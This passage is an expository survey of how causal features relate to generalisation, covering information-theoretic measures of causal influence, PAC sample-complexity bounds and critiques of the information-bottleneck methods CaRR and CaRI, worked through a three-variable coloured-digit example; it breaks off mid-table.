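# Causal Features and Generalisation: Information-Theoretic Accounts and PAC Sample-Complexity Bounds

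## Causal features, spurious features and two kinds of generalisation

In machine learning, a predictor is a rule that estimates one quantity, the target, from other quantities, called features. Some informative features are causes of the target. Others are effects of the target or share a cause with it, and these may predict it as well as the causes do, or better, as long as circumstances stay the same. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizable Information Theoretic Causal Representation*, give the example of a thermometer, whose reading predicts the air temperature well until somebody puts it into hot water.

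Many researchers claim that a predictor built on the causes of its target generalises better, meaning that it does better on cases outside its training data. This can mean that a predictor using causal features needs fewer training examples to reach a given accuracy, or that its accuracy lasts when it is used in another hospital, year or country, where the data look different. Neither claim implies the other. Arguments for the first draw on statistical learning theory, and arguments for the second draw on the theory of causation.

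### Structural causal models

The usual way to write down causes is the structural causal model. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, define it as a set of variables X₁, …, Xₙ, each with its own equation:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, which are its direct causes among the other variables. Uᵢ is a noise term for everything the model leaves out, and the noise terms are independent of one another. Drawing an arrow from each parent to each of its children gives a graph, which must not contain loops. The descendants of a variable are its children, their children, and so on. The sign := marks an assignment, as in a computer program, so its two sides cannot be swapped. For example, if altitude sets temperature, moving a weather station uphill cools it, but cooling the station doesn't change its altitude.

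The equations fix a joint distribution over all the variables. This distribution satisfies the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. Once the direct causes of Y are known, more remote causes add no information about Y, but its effects still do. The variables that together make all others redundant for predicting Y form its Markov blanket, which consists of the parents of Y, its children, and the other parents of those children. These other parents help to interpret the children. For example, a wet lawn is weaker evidence of rain if the sprinkler was on. On a fixed distribution, the best predictor therefore generally uses effects as well as causes, so discarding the effects usually loses some information.

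An intervention changes one or more of the equations. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation of X with a constant, which cuts X off from its usual causes. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise but keeps the same parents. An environment is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a location, a period or an experimental condition. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) treats each environment as the result of an intervention on one shared model. It allows only interventions that preserve the expected value of Y given its parents and keep the variance of Y's noise within a finite range. Without a restriction of this kind, an intervention could change the equation of Y itself, and no predictor could be relied on across environments.

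Causal features are the parents of the target, or a representation (a variable computed from the raw input and used in its place) that carries their information. Spurious features predict the target in the training data through a relation that can change in other data. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, most training photographs of cows show green pasture and most of those of camels show desert. A neural network learns to tell the animals apart by landscape, and it fails on a cow on a beach.

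The relation between a cause and its effect should be durable if the process that turns causes into an effect does not change merely because the causes are distributed differently. Schölkopf and colleagues call this assumption the principle of independent causal mechanisms. They illustrate it with weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes differs between the two countries, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude, P(T|A), should be nearly the same in both. The reverse conditional, P(A|T), lacks this stability because it depends on each country's geography as well as on the physics.

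### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a discrete variable Y measures uncertainty about it:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.469 bits. The mutual information of X and Y is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning X:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent, and the right-hand formula shows that it is symmetric in X and Y. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a shopper. Learning that she bought a laptop reduces uncertainty about whether she bought a laptop rucksack, and learning that she bought the rucksack reduces uncertainty about the laptop by the same amount. Yet it is sensible to recommend a rucksack to someone who owns a laptop, and not to recommend a laptop to someone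 because they own a rucksack.

The data processing inequality states that if X and Y are independent given Z, forming a chain X – Z – Y, then I(X;Z) ≥ I(X;Y), so information about X cannot increase along the chain. A representation computed from an input therefore never holds more information about the target than the input does. The information bottleneck, a method that compresses the input while keeping information relevant to the target, starts from this fact.

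### What a PAC bound guarantees

The theory of how many examples learning takes goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984), in which Valiant asked which classes of concepts a machine can learn in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps. The theory's guarantees are "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training sample, the error is at most ε.

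The simplest case, as Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) present it in *Understanding Machine Learning*, has a finite class H of candidate rules and a sample of m examples, each an independent draw from one distribution D. The learner practises empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing a rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample. Suppose also that some rule in H is perfect. Then the guarantee holds whenever

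m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

The proof bounds the probability that a bad rule, meaning one whose true error exceeds ε, makes no mistakes on the sample. A bad rule gets a single random example right with probability below 1 − ε, and all m right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them makes no mistakes on the sample is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound. Because a perfect rule exists, the learner always returns a rule with no training mistakes, and that rule has error at most ε unless a bad rule also made no mistakes on the sample.

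With ε and δ both at 0.05, this formula gives 199 examples for a class of a thousand rules and 337 for a class of a million, because the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the class size. If no rule in the class is perfect, the learner can only aim for an error within ε of the best rule's, and the number of examples in the standard bound then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

Sample complexity is the smallest number of examples that suffices for a stated ε and δ. The formula above gives only an upper bound on this number, so a class with a smaller bound than another does not necessarily need fewer examples. Dropping features shrinks H and reduces the bound equally whether those features were causes or effects, because the formula has no term for causation.

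### The gap on one distribution and the loss under a shift

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's guarantee holds for every distribution D, which can sound like protection against a change of distribution. It is no such thing. D may be anything, but the training examples and the future cases must both come from it. If the predictor trains on D and then goes to work on a different distribution D′, its disappointment has two parts:

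error on D′ − error on the sample = (error on D − error on the sample) + (error on D′ − error on D)

The first bracket is the in-distribution gap, which PAC bounds limit and which shrinks as m grows. The second bracket is the loss from the shift. Once the rule is fixed, this loss does not depend on m, and an ordinary PAC bound does not limit it. A common way to treat it is to define a set of environments and judge a predictor by its error in the worst one, as Arjovsky and colleagues do.

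Only some distribution shifts make the difference between causes and correlates matter for prediction. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) distinguish covariate shift, where the inputs change but P(Y|X) stays the same, from shifts in which some input is an effect of Y or shares a hidden cause with it. Under covariate shift, the rule that plain ERM approximates is also the right one in new environments. In the other cases, P(Y|X) differs between environments, and the rule that is optimal in training is wrong elsewhere, however much data the learner has.

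### A running example

A model with three binary variables is enough to distinguish the two brackets. It simplifies the coloured digits of Arjovsky and colleagues. They labelled images of handwritten digits by whether the digit was below five, reversed a quarter of the labels at random, and coloured each image red or green, usually according to its label. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) describes the same construction as a chain of variables, from digit to label to colour.

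In the simplified version, the cause C is a fair coin flip. The target Y is C flipped with probability 0.25. The colour S is Y flipped with probability 0.1 in training and 0.9 at test. The graph is C → Y → S, and both C and S belong to the Markov blanket of Y. The change from training to test is a soft intervention on S that does not change the equation for Y.

Y is 0 or 1 equally often, so it has 1 bit of entropy. Learning C leaves 0.811 bits, the entropy of a 25/75 coin, so I(C;Y) = 0.189 bits. Learning the colour S leaves 0.469 bits, so I(S;Y) = 0.531 bits. C and S disagree 30% of the time, so I(C;S) = 0.119 bits, which is less than either of the other two and consistent with the data processing inequality.

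| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the causal rule, "Y equals C" | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the colour rule, "Y equals S" | 90% | 10% |
| I(C;Y) | 0.189 bits | 0.189 bits |
| I(S;Y) | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |

A learner with both features and plenty of training data will predict from the colour, S. When C and S disagree in training, S is right three times in four, so the best available rule ignores C and scores 90%. More training data only reinforces this rule, which scores 10% at test.

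The last row of the table shows a problem with selecting durable features by their mutual information with the target. The colour has almost three times as much mutual information as the cause, and has exactly as much at test as in training, although the rule based on it fails at test. Mutual information measures how well one could predict Y from S after learning their relation afresh in each environment. Someone who did so at test would reverse the rule and be right 90% of the time, but a deployed predictor keeps using the relation it learned in training. Average logarithmic loss detects the reversal if the predictor's probabilities stay fixed at their training values. The predictor's loss on the colour then rises from 0.469 bits in training to 3.005 bits at test, whereas ignoring every feature and predicting 50/50 gives a loss of 1 bit. The causal rule's loss is 0.811 bits in both training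 and test.

The relation between colour and Y can also change while the colouring process stays the same. If the training probability stays at 0.1 and we intervene with do(C = 0), Y is 1 only 25% of the time. The probability that Y is 1 given S = 1 then drops from 90% to 75%, while the probability that Y is 1 given C = 0 remains 25%.

No intervention on C or S can change the causal rule's score, but the colour rule can still be more accurate. If the probability of a reversed colour rose only from 0.1 to 0.2, the colour rule would still score 80% and beat the causal rule. It does worse only once that probability exceeds 0.25.

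The neural networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on the actual images behaved much as the small model would suggest. Their two training environments reversed the colour with probability 0.2 and 0.1, so no rule could average more than 85% accuracy on fresh images from the two. ERM reached 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. The 2.4 points above the ceiling presumably come from fitting noise in the training images, which is a small in-distribution gap. Nearly all the rest of the fall comes from the shift.

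### Where the claim came from

Much of the argument goes back to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* by Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012). They separated causal prediction, from cause to effect, from anticausal prediction, from effect to cause, and argued that in the causal case P(Y|X) should stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes. They also cautioned that a rule fitted to finite data may still be poor where training inputs were rare, which later versions of the claim often omit. They state that they prove no theorems, and their evidence is a meta-analysis of three earlier studies on whether unlabelled data help. Their example of anticausal prediction is handwriting, since the intention to write a 7 produces the image. A fictional student in the paper by Arjovsky and colleagues objects that in most labelled data sets a person looks at the image and then writes the label,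 which makes the image the cause. The way the coloured digits were constructed determines whether the image or the label is the cause, but for real data someone has to argue for one or the other.

In a 2021 review, Schölkopf and colleagues wrote that a model made of separate causal mechanisms should need fewer examples to adapt to a new environment, because most of the mechanisms carry over. Their argument rests on the hypothesis that small shifts usually affect only a few mechanisms at once, and it concerns relearning after a shift, not the number of examples needed for initial training. They also pointed out that most work on causality starts with the causal variables already given, whereas camera data consist of pixels. They call the problem of finding the variables in such data causal representation learning.

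## Measuring causal information by intervention

In the running example, the colour S has more mutual information with the target Y than the cause C does, but repainting an image does not change Y. Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show whether a feature causes Y or Y causes the feature. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) notes that I(X;Y) can also be positive with no arrow from X to Y, if some variable Z causes both. Conditioning on Z does not always solve the problem. If X is a near-perfect copy of Z, it adds almost no information once Z is known, so I(X;Y|Z) is close to zero even when X strongly influences Y.

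Interventional measures replace P(Y|X = x), the distribution of Y among cases where X is x, with P(Y|do(X = x)), the distribution of Y after someone sets X to x. In the running example, Y still has 1 bit of entropy after the colour is set, so the colour carries 0 bits about Y under intervention. Setting the cause C reduces the entropy of Y to 0.811 bits, so C carries 0.189 bits. Both figures are the same in training and at test because the shift changes only the equation for S.

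Several formulas express this idea. They agree on the running example but can differ widely once X and Y share a cause.

### Information flow

Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, compare the problem with tracking water in a river, where one adds a dye that the river does not normally contain. They take the formula for mutual information and put interventions in place of observations:

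I(X → Y) = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y|do(x)) log₂ [ p(y|do(x)) / Σₓ′ p(x′) p(y|do(x′)) ]

This is the mutual information that X and Y would have if somebody set X at random, with its usual frequencies but independently of everything else. A second version, I(X → Y|do(Z)), also holds other variables Z fixed by intervention, which blocks the routes from X to Y that pass through them.

One of their examples has a fair coin W, two variables A and B that copy it, and an output equal to A XOR B, which is 1 only when A and B differ. Without intervention, A and B always match, so the output is always 0. A and B have 1 bit of mutual information, but no information flows between them. W and the output have no mutual information given B, yet the flow from W to the output is 1 bit when an intervention holds B fixed, because W then changes A without changing B.

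Another example shows that observation alone cannot always distinguish between causal mechanisms. In the first of two machines, the output copies A. In the second, the output copies A when A and B agree and is set by a coin toss when they differ. Without intervention, A and B always agree, so the two machines produce identical data. When B is held fixed by intervention, however, the information flow from A to the output is 1 bit in the first machine and 0.31 bits in the second.

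### The strength of an arrow

Janzing and colleagues measure a single arrow in the graph instead of the total effect of one variable on another. They begin with five postulates:

- Removing arrows of zero strength must leave a graph that still satisfies the causal Markov condition.
- If the whole graph is X → Y, the strength of the arrow is I(X;Y).
- The strength depends only on how Y responds to its parents and on the joint distribution of those parents.
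- The strength is at least the mutual information between X and Y given Y's other parents.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

Their measure treats the arrow as a wire. They cut it and feed the loose end with an independent copy of X, drawn from the usual distribution of X. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (an average log-ratio of probabilities, zero only for identical distributions) from the original joint distribution to the one after the cut. If Y has parents X and Z, this comes to

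C(X → Y) = Σ p(x,y,z) log₂ [ p(y|x,z) / Σₓ′ p(y|x′,z) p(x′) ]

Janzing and colleagues illustrate the cut with a vaccine that works less well in old people, who also ask for it more often. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to giving out the same number of doses at random. They prove that the strength equals I(X;Y|Z) plus a nonnegative correction that is zero when X and Z are independent. The correction adds back the influence that conditional mutual information misses when X is nearly a copy of Z.

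An arrow from X to Y can be strong even when X only passes on variation that originates in its own causes. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) accepts that the measure meets its postulates but rejects it as a way to divide responsibility among causes.

### Causal entropy and causal information gain

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, start from entropy. They want to know how far somebody who can set X reduces the uncertainty about Y. The answer depends on which values that person chooses, so the definition includes an intervention protocol X′, a distribution over the settings of X. Causal entropy is the average entropy of Y after the intervention, and causal information gain is the reduction from the entropy Y had before:

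H_c(Y|do(X ~ X′)) = Σₓ p_X′(x) H(Y|do(X = x))

I_c(Y|do(X ~ X′)) = H(Y) − H_c(Y|do(X ~ X′))

Their example is an ice-cream shop where temperature and advertising determine sales, and temperature also determines how many people wear shorts. Shorts have 0.56 bits of mutual information with sales and advertising has 0.41, so a manager who ranked the two by mutual information would try to raise sales by getting more people to wear shorts. The causal information gain is 0 for shorts and 0.41 bits for advertising.

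If X has no effect on Y, the gain is zero under every protocol, but zero gain does not imply that X has no effect. Simoes and colleagues prove this with a model in which a switch M, which also influences X, determines whether Y equals X or its opposite. With the model's one free parameter at 0.1, Y is 1 in 90% of cases without intervention, in 10% after do(X = 1), and in 90% after do(X = 0). Setting X to 1 reverses the odds, but all three distributions have the same entropy, so the gain is zero. (The printed proof mistakenly gives both interventions the same distribution, but this does not affect the conclusion.)

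Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, found two further departures from ordinary information theory. One is that causal information gain can be negative, because an intervention can make Y less predictable. Suppose that X is 0 in 99% of cases, that Y is always 0 when X is 0, and that Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when X is 1. Y then has an entropy of about 0.05 bits, and always setting X to 1 raises it to 1 bit.

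The data processing inequality also fails. Simoes and colleagues consider a chain X → Y → Z in which X takes two values with equal probability. The first value leads to either of two values of Y at random, the second leads to a third value of Y, and Z merges the two random ones. If the protocol always sets X to its first value, the gain is 0.5 bits for Y and 1 bit for Z, although Z is further from the intervention. If the protocol instead chose both values of X with equal probability, as happens without intervention, each gain would be 1 bit.

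### Where the measures disagree

The 2024 paper also proves that causal entropy is an ordinary conditional entropy in the system where somebody sets X at random. This makes the relation between flow and gain easy to derive. Both subtract the causal entropy from a baseline. Information flow takes as its baseline the entropy of Y once X is random, whereas causal information gain takes the entropy of Y in the undisturbed system. If the protocol follows the usual distribution of X, then

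I_c − I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|do(X = X′))

The difference is the change in Y's total entropy when X is cut off from its causes. It is zero without confounding. If, in addition, all the dependence between X and Y comes from X's effect on Y, both quantities equal the ordinary mutual information.

The following table gives the value of each formula in bits. In the last row, which is for the XOR machine, X is one of the two copies and Y is the output.

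| From X to Y | Mutual information | Information flow | Causal information gain | Arrow strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause C to target | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0.189 |
| Colour S to target | 0.531 | 0 | 0 | no arrow |
| Switch that reverses X | 0.211 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.680 |
| XOR of two copies | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

In the XOR machine, setting one copy breaks its agreement with the other and turns a constant output into a fair coin flip, so the gain is −1. The flow is 0 because both settings of X produce the same fair coin flip. Janzing and colleagues regard the zero flow as a failure, since the output would not be constant without the arrow. Their objection holds if the purpose is to decide which arrows a graph needs. But zero is the right value for someone who wants to steer the output by setting one copy, because the choice of setting does not change the output's distribution.

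The measures also differ in what must be known to compute them, and arrow strength requires the most. Information flow between two variables requires the distribution of X and the result of setting X to each value that occurs in that distribution, which a randomised experiment could supply. Causal information gain requires the entropy of Y, a protocol and the results of the interventions in that protocol. Arrow strength requires the full graph, no hidden common causes, and the response of Y to combinations of parent values that may never occur together. *Inferring latent structures via information inequalities* (2014) loosens the requirement about hidden causes by deriving a lower bound on causal strength from observable entropies when pairs of variables also share ancestors.

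### The Causal Information Bottleneck

An ordinary information bottleneck minimises I(X;T) − βI(Y;T), where T is the compressed version of X and β ≥ 0 sets the price of losing information about Y. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, replace the second mutual information with causal information gain:

L[q(t|x)] = I(X;T) − β I_c(Y|do(T))

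They call T an abstraction of X, meaning a function of X and independent noise. The method adjusts only the encoder q(t|x), which gives the probability of each value of T for each value of X. An abstraction is optimal at level D if its causal information gain for Y is exactly D and no other abstraction with that gain has a smaller I(X;T). The user chooses β instead of D, and a larger β generally puts more weight on control and less on compression.

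T is not a physical quantity, so do(T = t) needs a definition. Simoes and colleagues read it as an instruction to set X to one of the values that the encoder associates with t. They obtain the probabilities from Bayes' rule with a prior p*(x) over settings of X, which they take to be uniform:

p*(x|t) = q(t|x) p*(x) / Σₓ′ q(t|x′) p*(x′)

The effect of setting T is then the average effect of those settings of X:

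p(y|do(T = t)) = Σₓ p*(x|t) p(y|do(X = x))

The same prior fixes how often each t is chosen in the protocol. The two terms of the objective therefore use different distributions of X. Compression depends on how often each value occurs in the data, while control weights every value equally, however rare.

Nobody needs to run the interventions if the data contain a set of variables Z that satisfies the backdoor criterion. Such a set contains no descendants of X and blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X, so that comparing cases with the same Z removes the confounding. The distribution after an intervention on T then follows from observational data:

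p(y|do(T = t)) = Σ_z p(z) Σₓ p(y|x,z) p*(x|t)

The sum can be computed only if each relevant setting of X occurs with each value of Z. If no suitable Z is available, the analyst may still be able to derive p(y|do(X = x)) from the graph by other rules, and the rest of the method stays the same.

### Finding the encoder

The standard algorithm for the ordinary bottleneck alternates between simple updates, and its derivation relies on mutual information being a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Causal information gain can be negative, so it is not such a divergence and the derivation does not apply to it. Simoes and colleagues use projected gradient descent instead, though they do not prove that an alternating algorithm is impossible. Each step moves the encoder's probabilities in the direction that lowers the objective, then replaces the probabilities for each x with the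 nearest set that is non-negative and sums to 1.

This procedure can stop at a local minimum, so a second version sometimes jumps to a random nearby encoder. It always accepts a jump that lowers the objective. It accepts a jump that raises the objective with a probability that shrinks as the increase gets larger and as a "temperature" parameter falls. If it rejects the jump, it takes an ordinary gradient step. The search still often settled on encoders that left some values of T unused, so the method adds a penalty for unused values and runs several searches at once. It was tested on three small constructed models.

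### What full control selects

Two values of X belong to the same causal class if setting X to either gives Y the same distribution. Simoes and colleagues prove that when control is all that matters and T has exactly as many values as there are classes, every optimal encoder assigns each class its own value of T. The proof uses the concavity of entropy. If a value of T combines settings with different effects, it produces a mixture of distributions for Y, and the entropy of a mixture exceeds the average entropy of its parts.

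The proof also shows why the misleading zeros of causal information gain do little harm here. The baseline H(Y) is the same for every encoder, so only differences in gain affect the choice. For the switch that reverses X, an abstraction that keeps X has a gain of 0. An abstraction that discards X has a gain of −0.531, because setting that abstraction amounts to setting X by a coin toss. The method therefore keeps X, even though D = 0 seems to indicate no control.

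In the running example, let X be the pair (C, S) and let T take two values. When C and S are both set by intervention, Y depends only on C, so maximising full control gives T = C. An ordinary bottleneck with no compression penalty gives T = S, the two-way split that best predicts Y in training. If a compression penalty is added to the control objective, T = C retains 1 bit about X and provides 0.189 bits of control, so it beats a constant T only if β exceeds about 5.3.

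This result requires the analyst to know that the colour is an effect of Y. No set of variables satisfies the backdoor criterion for the pair, because the arrow from Y to S is a backdoor path into X with no intermediate variable to condition on. The graph still implies the correct distribution, p(y|do(c,s)) = p(y|c). An analyst who overlooked the arrow and adjusted for nothing would use p(y|c,s), and the causal bottleneck would then select the colour, with an apparent gain of 0.408 bits. The method does not discover which features are causes, so it keeps causal information only if the user supplies the right causal assumptions.

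### Control is not prediction

The method works only with discrete variables, and its encoder is a table with one entry for each pair of values of X and T. Such a table is manageable for four binary genes, which have 16 joint values, but not for black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, which have 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values. Simoes and colleagues suggest neural networks for continuous variables as future work.

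A more basic limit is that the best variable for controlling Y may predict it poorly. The paper describes mice from laboratory and wild strains, in which strain affects both body mass and the frequency of certain mutations. One mutation has no effect on mass, so a full-control abstraction ignores it. But the mutation can help someone who can't observe the strain to infer it and so predict mass, including in any new population where strain and mutation remain linked.

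The conflict is greatest when every input is an effect of the target. In the handwriting example, no intervention on the image changes what the writer intended, so the causal information gain is zero for every abstraction. If compression has any positive weight in the objective, the optimal T is therefore a constant. A classifier built on that T would have to guess, because T discards all the information in the image, which is the classifier's only evidence about the target.

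The objective does not include a predictor's error, either in training or after a shift. A gain of zero for the colour shows that its relation to Y does not run from S to Y, but not how likely that relation is to change or by how much. The method also gives no bound on the number of examples. Its definitions treat the joint distribution as known, and the 2024 study of causal entropy leaves the design of estimators and their rate of convergence to future work.

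## Learning causal features with an information bottleneck

The causal bottleneck of Simoes and colleagues requires its user to supply causal knowledge. Yang and colleagues designed CaRR in 2022 to work without such knowledge. It aims to extract the parents of Y from observational data alone, given an input that mixes causes, effects and other variables. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Specify Robust Causal Representation from Mixed Observations*, revised the derivation and renamed the method CaRI. Both versions maximise an ordinary information bottleneck objective with one added term, so whether they find causes depends on what the bottleneck and that term can detect.

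### The ordinary bottleneck

Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999. It seeks a representation Z of the input X that maximises

I(Z;Y) − λ I(Z;X)

The first term rewards information about the target, and the second applies a penalty of λ for every bit that Z retains about the input. This is the ordinary bottleneck of the previous section, with Z in place of T and λ in place of 1/β. At λ = 0, there is no penalty for keeping the whole input. Once λ reaches 1, a constant Z is optimal because, by the data processing inequality, Z cannot hold more information about Y than about X.

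The encoder q(z|x) may be random. With information measured in nats, the best one satisfies

q(z|x) ∝ q(z) exp(−D[P(Y|x) ‖ P(Y|z)] / λ)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each input goes mostly to values of z whose distribution of Y resembles its own. The only property of x in this formula is P(Y|x), the distribution of the target given that input in the training data. Two inputs with the same P(Y|x) receive the same code, whether a cause or an effect is responsible for it.

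The bottleneck is closely related to the minimal sufficient statistic. Z is sufficient for Y if X adds nothing about Y once Z is known. It is minimal if every other sufficient statistic determines it, so any further compression would lose information about Y. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010) expressed both properties through mutual information. A sufficient Z has I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), the maximum for any representation, and a minimal sufficient Z has the lowest I(Z;X) among the sufficient ones.

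In the running example, X is the pair (C, S), the cause and the colour. In training, the four values of X give Y = 1 with probabilities 0.04, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.96. These probabilities all differ, so merging any two values of X loses information about Y, and the minimal sufficient statistic is the whole pair.

Mutual information is hard to compute for images, so neural networks work with bounds on it. Alemi, Fischer, Dillon and Murphy published the usual version in 2016, in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. One network provides the encoder q(z|x), a second network g(y|z) predicts the target from z, and a chosen distribution r(z), the prior, stands in for the true distribution of codes. Training maximises

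E[log g(y|z)] − λ E[D(q(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

No predictor's average log-probability can exceed −H(Y|Z), so the first term plus the constant H(Y) is at most I(Z;Y). The average divergence in the second term equals I(Z;X) plus the divergence of the true distribution of codes from the prior, so it is at least I(Z;X). Adding H(Y) to the whole expression therefore gives a lower bound on the bottleneck objective.

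### From parents to the bottleneck

Yang and colleagues consider two graphs. In the simpler one, the parents pa cause both Y and a group of non-descendants nd, and Y causes its descendants dc. The observed input is X = h(pa, nd, dc), where the mixing function h loses no information. The running example fits this graph, with C as the parent, S as the descendant and no non-descendants nd.

Their derivation starts from the claim that the parents are a minimal sufficient statistic, because information about them decays along the arrows of the graph. This leads to a constrained optimisation problem in which, among all representations with the most information about Y and nd, the parents should be the one with the least information about nd and dc.

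This theorem fails in the running example. With no nd, the constraint requires the maximum information about Y, which is the 0.601 bits that the pair (C, S) provides. The cause alone provides 0.189 bits, so it does not satisfy the constraint. The proof assumes that the parents hold all the information about Y that X contains, which is false when X includes an informative effect. The assumption would hold if Y were a noiseless function of its parents, but then an effect that revealed Y exactly would also be sufficient, and sufficiency could not distinguish it from the parents.

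The next step turns the constraint into a single objective:

I(Z;Y,nd) − λ I(Z;nd,dc)

This objective is causal because it penalises information about the effects of Y. The cause C shares only 0.119 bits with the colour, so its penalty is small, whereas the colour is penalised for a full bit. Among all deterministic summaries of the pair, C scores highest for any λ between about 0.61 and 1.59.

To compute this objective, however, one has to know which parts of X are effects. Yang and colleagues therefore replace both terms with bounds:

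I(Z;Y) ≤ I(Z;Y,nd)

I(Z;nd,dc) ≤ I(Z;X)

Both inequalities are correct. Adding variables never lowers mutual information, and nd and dc are functions of X. Together the inequalities give the ordinary bottleneck, I(Z;Y) − λI(Z;X), which is never greater than the objective it replaces. But a representation that maximises this lower bound need not maximise the original objective. The substitution removes the only term that distinguished causes from effects, so in the running example the penalty on C rises from 0.119 bits to 1 bit, the same as the unchanged penalty on S.

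CaRI uses a different definition of sufficiency. Yang and colleagues require only that the parents and non-descendants add no information about Y once Z is known, so that p(y|z,pa,nd) = p(y|z). This definition leaves out the effects, and C meets it. They also want Z to drop causes that don't help predict Y. Their example is a fire in a room, which needs both oxygen and a struck match. If oxygen is always present, it carries no information about whether there is a fire.

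The optimisation problem lets the effects back in because it still maximises I(Z;Y) over everything computable from X, and the pair gives 0.601 bits while C gives 0.189. The proof also assumes that Z blocks the path between X and the descendants, and that the functions linking parents, non-descendants and descendants are invertible, so that the problem can be expressed in terms of X alone. C does not satisfy the first assumption, because the colour is part of X and knowing C cannot make X independent of it. If the links were invertible and noiseless, causes and effects would carry identical information, and no objective built from mutual information could separate them.

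Yang and colleagues acknowledged the problem in both papers. In 2022, they wrote that the tractable objective "cannot correctly discern" parents and descendants. A year later, they called the assumption behind the bottleneck strong and said that the objective makes it very hard to tell causes from spurious variables in real applications.

### What compression removes first

The cause C and the colour S are both fair coins, so each retains exactly 1 bit about X when kept alone, and both incur the same penalty. S carries 0.342 bits more about Y than C does, so C scores lower than S at every value of λ.

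Among deterministic summaries with two values, the colour S predicts Y best, and none other than C and S carries more than 0.395 bits about Y. Keeping C as well as S adds 0.070 bits about Y but requires another 0.881 bits about X, which is worthwhile only if λ is below about 0.08. As λ increases, so does the pressure to compress. Between 0.08 and 0.53, the best deterministic summary drops the cause C and keeps only the colour S, and above 0.53 it is a constant.

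The implementation favours the colour further. CaRR and CaRI both centre the prior on the label, near 0 for examples with y = 0 and near 1 for those with y = 1. One stated purpose is to avoid trivial representations. With a label-dependent prior, the penalty bounds I(Z;X|Y), the information Z holds about the input beyond what the label gives. This quantity is lower for the colour (0.469 bits) than for the cause (0.811 bits) because the colour follows the label more closely.

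### Shifting the representation inside the model

To restore the distinction, both methods add a term based on intervention. The reasoning behind it is sound, since changing a cause of Y changes Y, while changing an effect of Y does not. CaRR expresses this as a counterfactual, meaning what the label of a particular case would have been if Z had been different. CaRI expresses it as an intervention effect, the difference that setting Z makes to the distribution of Y. The computation is nearly the same in both. The model moves each representation z to another value z̄ and compares how well it predicts the label from each. Setting aside adversarial noise, the full objective is

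I(Z;Y) − λ I(Z;X) − I(Z̄;Y)

CaRR adds 0.8 to z when the label is 0 and subtracts 0.8 when the label is 1. In CaRI, a second network takes x and computes the shift, and a penalty keeps the square of the shift near 0.8. The robust versions of both methods also perturb z and z̄ with the most damaging noise inside a small ball, to represent the noise in Y's equation.

Moving z inside the model is not an intervention in the world. To intervene on the colour, somebody has to repaint the image and then check the label. Training includes no such step. The labels come from the original data, and z̄ never enters the process that generates Y. Yang and colleagues argue that the interventional probability can be computed from observational data:

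P(Y = y|do(Z = ẑ)) = E[P(Y = y|ẑ)]

The right-hand side is the model's ordinary prediction from ẑ, so the equation treats setting Z as equivalent to observing it. This is correct if Z is an unconfounded cause of Y, but the term was supposed to establish that. The equation is wrong for the colour, because observing S = 1 raises the probability of Y = 1 to 0.9, while setting S to 1 leaves it at 0.5.

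The term can even favour the wrong feature. Suppose the shift swaps the two values of Z. Mutual information stays the same, as it did when the colour was reversed at test, so the exact value of I(Z;Y) − I(Z̄;Y) is zero for both C and S. But both methods approximate this difference using a predictor's logarithmic loss, which does change. For a predictor fitted to the unshifted values, the swap increases the loss by 0.79 bits if Z is the cause and by 2.54 bits if Z is the colour. The approximated term is therefore higher for the colour, because the colour is the stronger predictor.

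CaRR's shift also depends on the label, whereas an intervention on a feature does not depend on the outcome. If the representations lie near their labels, as the prior encourages, the shift moves 0 to 0.8 and 1 to 0.2, so each example ends up close to the other class. The term then trains the predictor to separate the classes clearly. This may make its predictions more stable when noise disturbs z, but the same would be true if the representation were built on effects rather than causes.

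The following table compares the criteria on the running example. The first four rows are in bits and the last two are differences in probability.

| | Cause C | Colour S |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the target, I(Z;Y) | 0.189 | 0.531 |
| Penalty for information about effects, I(Z;dc) | 0.119 | 1 |
| Penalty in the ordinary bottleneck, I(Z;X) | 1 | 1 |
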